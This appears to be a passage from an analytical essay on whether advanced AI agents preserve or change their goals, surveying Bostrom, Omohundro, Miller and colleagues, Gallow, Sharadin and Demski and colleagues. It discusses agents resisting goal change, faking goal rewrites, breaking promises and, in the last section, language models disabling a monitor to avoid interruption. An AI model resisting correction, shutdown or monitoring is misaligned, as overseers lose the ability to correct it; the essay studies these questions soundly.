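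An extended version also lets the agent refuse changes to its successors, the agents it creates, again without losing any value. It scores actions as if the agent had refused every change, so building an obedient successor no longer counts as a loss. This version also penalises any action that creates a successor that isn't corrigible, or whose own successors wouldn't be. The penalty is larger than any difference in value between actions under the original goal, so the agent in the construction example would accept the loss of 0.1 and build machines that stop.

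The proof assumes that the designers know which actions create such successors. The paper leaves a full definition of these actions for later work and suggests that, for now, a list of them could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, so no general test can complete the list. He also shows that checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, so designers could penalise every successor that hasn't passed such a check. However, a successor could pass and still resist correction later.

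## How stable should we expect the goals of advanced agents to be?

In 2008 Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any kind will share certain "basic drives", including one to protect their own utility functions. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Bostrom), so his claim allows for designs that try to counteract it, such as utility indifference. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

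Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument, which he calls goal-content integrity, is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason now to prevent that goal from changing. This assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires the agent to do so.

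Bostrom's argument is easiest to picture with an agent whose goal will stay the same unless somebody interferes. But the formal models showed that an agent whose utility function will change on its own has to intervene to keep its present goal.

### Early change, then stability

If an agent with a drifting utility function tries to preserve its present goal, we should expect an early change followed by stability. The agent alters itself once it can foresee the drift, knows how to stop it, and expects the gains to outweigh the losses. Its weights are constant from then on, and under the conditions of Everitt's and Hibbard's theorems it has no further reason to change them. Someone who first observed the agent after this change would see it resist every change to its goal, and might wrongly assume that it had always had that goal.

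An agent keeps the goal it had when it first became able to modify itself. Suppose an agent can make one unit of A or one unit of B each day for 1,000 days. On day 1 it values a unit of A at 0.9 and a unit of B at 0.1. Each day 0.1 moves from A to B, until the values reach 0.1 and 0.9 on day 9 and stay there. If the agent learns to fix its weights on day 4, when they are 0.6 and 0.4, it will make A from then on. It would give up about 199 units of utility to do this, because otherwise its later selves would make B on the last 995 days, losing 0.2 a day by its day-4 weights. If it learns on day 6 instead, when the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, it will make B from then on without needing to alter itself, because its later selves will also prefer B.

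The date when an agent acts to preserve its current goal may depend on when it gets access to its own code, or when it understands itself well enough to predict how its goal will drift. Neither depends on whether its goal at that time is good or is the one its designers wanted.

This complicates two of the ways Bostrom suggests for predicting what a superintelligence will want. The first is to look at the goal its designers gave it, if they were competent enough to make it pursue that goal stably. If the agent's goals drift, we would also need to know when it will gain control of its own weights. The second applies to an AI made by copying a human brain, which might inherit human motives. But if it also inherited present bias and could edit itself, it might soon remove that bias from its later selves.

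### Bostrom's four exceptions

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goal. In each, the agent still decides by the goal it has at the time, so the change passes the replacement test. An agent can therefore pass the test by giving up a goal as well as by protecting one.

The first is social signalling. Other agents may be able to see an agent's goals and use them to predict its behaviour. If they won't make a deal with an agent they can't trust, the agent may adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them check that it has. Omohundro had suggested a more hostile use of the same idea, in which an agent might add a term to its utility function that favours revenge even at a loss, and then show it to a possible attacker (quoted in Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality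 Thesis*).

Others may also care what the agent's goals are, not just how it behaves. Suppose a father will leave his money only to a child who truly loves the family business. A child who wants the money has a reason to learn to love the business, even if the father would never check how well the child ran it. Bostrom adds that an agent might instead change its goals to frustrate other people's preferences about them.

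An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. Such a preference can also give the agent a reason to let its goals drift. Someone who wants their values to keep maturing would not want a pill that froze those values as they are now.

Finally, storing part of a utility function may use more resources than that part is worth. Suppose one part matters only in a situation with a one-in-a-million chance of arising, and having it then would be worth 1,000 units. Its expected value is 0.001 units, so if storing it uses resources worth 0.01 units, the agent does better by deleting it. Similarly, after Parfit's man takes the pill, his pain on Tuesdays no longer affects his choices, so he could stop keeping track of it and lose nothing by his own standards.

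### A promise to Alice

Miller and colleagues examine the signalling exception in more detail. In one of their games, Alice can be nice or mean to an artificial agent, which promises to reward her if she is nice. An agent that cares only about paperclips gets 50 of them if Alice is mean, 100 if she is nice and it keeps the reward, and 80 if she is nice and it gives the reward to her. Once Alice has been nice, the agent does better by breaking its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 50.

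The agent could instead rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 30 paperclips. After Alice has been nice, paying her is then worth 80 to the agent and not paying is worth 70. If Alice can see the change, she will be nice and the agent will pay her. The agent ends up with 80 paperclips. By its original utility function, that is 30 more than before, so it would give up as many as 30 paperclips to make the change.

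According to Miller and colleagues, an agent that wants to change its utility function will usually meet three conditions. It expects the change to lead to better results by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and those others can see at least part of its function. Hibbard's proposition excludes such cases by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program.

If an agent deals with many people over a long period, a good reputation might make it unnecessary for the agent to rewrite itself. Miller and colleagues reply that the agent may gain more from cheating once than from keeping its reputation. They add that other agents have less reason to trust the reputation of an agent that can rewrite itself, since its past behaviour may not predict what it will want next.

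A story about a paperclip maximiser illustrates the possible results. Its programmers are likely to switch it off, so it wants to promise to look after them, but they would know that it could break the promise as soon as it was safe. It therefore changes its utility function to give their wishes half the weight, and later gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. Because of these changes, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

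The agent then protects its new goal against the old one. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism in its code to restore the original goal, and it uses considerable computing power to look for one. Its earlier self would have had good reason to install such a mechanism, because the best change according to its original utility function was one that only looked permanent. The altered agent is now in the position of Parfit's man on Monday, trying to stop a later self with different values from taking over.

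The stability of an agent's goal should depend on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than all others to keep its utility function, because it needn't care how they treat it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. In intense competition between many similar agents, they expect each to give up almost all of its original goal in favour of whatever helps it bargain and survive. This last prediction rests on a story and some simple games. It also assumes that agents can show each other their goals convincingly, which may be difficult because an agent clever enough to rewrite its utility function may also be able to fake the change.

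Bargaining can give a drifting agent another reason to fix its weights early. A lender, for example, has to consider whether the borrower's goals will change before the loan is due. The borrower can remove that worry by showing that its weights will stay the same.

### If the agent's desires were random

Many arguments about goal preservation start from a particular goal, such as making paperclips. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow instead asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats them as randomly drawn from all possible desires and works out which choices they would make rational.

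In his main example, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, she never has a reason to prefer new desires. There is a 50% chance that she prefers *b*, in which case she keeps her present ones. Otherwise she prefers *a*, which she will get either way, so she doesn't mind whether her desires change.

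Gallow then allows her to care about the change itself. If she changes, she gets *a* with altered desires, whereas if she doesn't, she gets the better of *a* and *b* with the desires she has now. He concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the appeal of each of the three outcomes is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance is 2/3, because each is equally likely to be the best and she keeps her desires in two of them. If she could choose between nine things instead of two, it would be 9/10.

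Keeping her desires benefits Sia because she can still choose whatever suits them. If she could bind herself to choose *b* even after the change, changing would also give her two outcomes to pick from, and she would be equally likely to prefer keeping or changing her desires. This agrees with the earlier finding that an agent has less need to replace its later self if it can bind that self's choices.

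The calculation is the same whichever option requires Sia to act. If her desires will change unless she intervenes, there is still a 2/3 chance that she'll prefer to stop the change. Gallow's result therefore supports self-replacement as well as leaving oneself alone. But intervening may also involve things Sia doesn't want, and the result doesn't show that these will be minor. Gallow warns against assuming they will be, even for a superintelligence, since we know nothing about what Sia wants.

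His definition of random desires requires us to expect every possible world to satisfy Sia equally well, and to think she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount. Learning how much she likes one world must also give us no information about how much she likes any other. This last assumption is hard to accept, because an agent that likes *a* will probably like it almost as much after its desires change. But relaxing it strengthens the result here. If she likes each prize almost equally with and without the change, there is a 50% chance that she prefers *b* and keeps her desires. If she prefers *a*, she is about as likely to keep her desires as to change them, so the overall chance that she keeps them is about 3/4.

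The random draw itself is a bigger problem, because designers train an agent for particular tasks, which may make some desires much more likely than others. Gallow considers this a fair concern but sets it aside, along with the question of whether an intelligent machine must have desires at all.

The bias Gallow finds is also modest. In a comment, he explains that Sia is somewhat more likely not to want her desires changed, which differs from wanting to retain them because if she dies, she neither retains her desires nor changes them. He also claims the bias only for many simple decisions, because he knows of no natural way to say how likely each kind of decision is.

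In some decisions, though, an agent serves its present goal better by letting that goal change. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press only the right button, and pressing the right one makes her want to press only the left. She could keep her present goal by pressing the right button forever, but then she would never do what she wants. If she presses the left button and lets her goal change, her next self will press the right one and change it back, so she will press the left button half the time.

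Another result in Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, is that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. A reader objected that most of the best plans might still begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology, and that this is what people mean when they say that different goals lead to similar behaviour. Gallow replied that he didn't know what randomly chosen agents would do in the reader's example. The objection has less force against his result about desires, because there he calculates the chance of an opening step.

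### Keeping a goal rather than what?

Bostrom argues that keeping a goal makes an agent more likely to achieve it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what alternative Bostrom is comparing this with. He imagines Artie, who will get a job if he writes to the head of the department or to the dean, but not if he writes to the president of the college. If Artie didn't write to the head, he would write to the dean. So writing to the head guarantees that he gets the job, but makes him no more likely to get it than not writing to the head would.

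Sharadin's solution is to specify the alternative an action is being compared with. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. Specifying the alternative also makes some claims less alarming. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he eats people rather than poison, but this should worry us only if he is likely to face that choice.

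Sharadin applies this to the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Such an agent would probably do better with extreme resources than with none, but it may rarely have to choose between the two. Extreme resources often help no more than moderate ones. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with a dollar as with a million.

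He doesn't work out the case of goal preservation, but the same questions apply. Keeping a goal helps an agent achieve almost any goal that takes a long time, but it doesn't help someone who wants gum right now. It also doesn't follow that an agent should replace its later self rather than sign a contract, or take extreme precautions rather than moderate ones. For example, a second pill adds nothing once Parfit's man has taken one that works.

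The objection to Bostrom's general claim is weaker when the agent's utility function drifts. An agent with a constant utility function may rarely have to choose between keeping its goal and losing it, since usually someone else has to threaten the goal first. A drifting agent routinely faces that choice because it will lose its goal unless it acts.

Sharadin also considers a view on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain counted is progress. On this view, protecting the wish to count wouldn't promote the goal, because it doesn't add to the count, even though the agent will count more grains later if it still wants to. Supporters usually cover such cases by combining this view with one based on probability, which again raises the question of what to compare.

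He suspects that even where these reasons exist, they are usually weak. The replacement test measures their strength for an agent whose goals change over time. The reason was worth 1 unit to Parfit's man and about 199 to the agent that makes A and B.

### What an agent would pass on

An agent might change its goals but keep its way of making decisions, or the reverse. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies which properties an agent would pass on to its later selves. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. One stage of an agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. In this sense, Parfit's man on Monday trusts his Tuesday self only after taking the pill.

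Demski and colleagues doubt that a single desirable property will usually tile by itself. For example, an argument that an agent will stay honest may depend on how the agent forms beliefs and makes decisions. If the agent might change those, the argument no longer holds.

Several theorems concern updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best in advance. The simplest covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. For instance, instead of altering its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then behave exactly as the altered robot would have. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent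 makes every decision in advance, which leaves no later self for it to trust.

An updateless agent that chooses one action at a time may have a reason to change how it decides. Suppose it must press a red or green button on each of two attempts. It knows which attempt it is on but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a 1/3 chance that it presses green on the other attempt, it will press red. An agent that chose both presses together would always get the $10, so this agent would gain by starting to choose that way, while keeping the same goal of getting money.

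Demski and colleagues show that an agent of this kind doesn't prefer to modify itself if they assume there are no such coordination failures. In their most detailed result, the agent needn't know what its later self will choose, but it must know how that self will choose and how good the choice will be. They compare knowing how good the choice will be to knowing how good a chess move will be before finding it. Each self-modification can also change only one response to one situation. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and expect realistic versions to need a better account of agents with limited computing power.

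These results assume one fixed utility function, so they don't apply to Parfit's man before he takes the pill. On Monday he may fully approve of how his Tuesday self makes decisions and object only to what it wants. He would then pass on his decision procedure but replace his Tuesday self's goals with his current ones.

The results also suggest that Alice's agent may not need to change its goal. If Alice responds to what the agent would do, an updateless agent can pay the reward without rewriting its utility function, because a policy of paying gets it 80 paperclips and a policy of not paying gets it 50. It would need to rewrite its utility function only if Alice could see what it wants but not how it decides. An agent that can make credible promises without changing its goal has one less reason to change it. Miller and colleagues say that the choice of decision theory probably matters in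 cases like Alice's, but they don't pursue the question.

### Trained language models

The coding experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation*, described earlier, gives some indirect evidence about trained language models. The models were willing to disable the monitor, so they will sometimes act to prevent an interruption to their task. This doesn't show that they protect values acquired in training, because instructions describing a different goal nearly eliminated the behavior. The experiment also doesn't test time-indexed preferences, because the models were avoiding a shutdown, not a later self that would give different weights to the same dates. Testing those preferences would require a model whose weights change predictably. The experimenter would have to tell the model about the change and offer it a way to prevent the change at some loss to its present goal.
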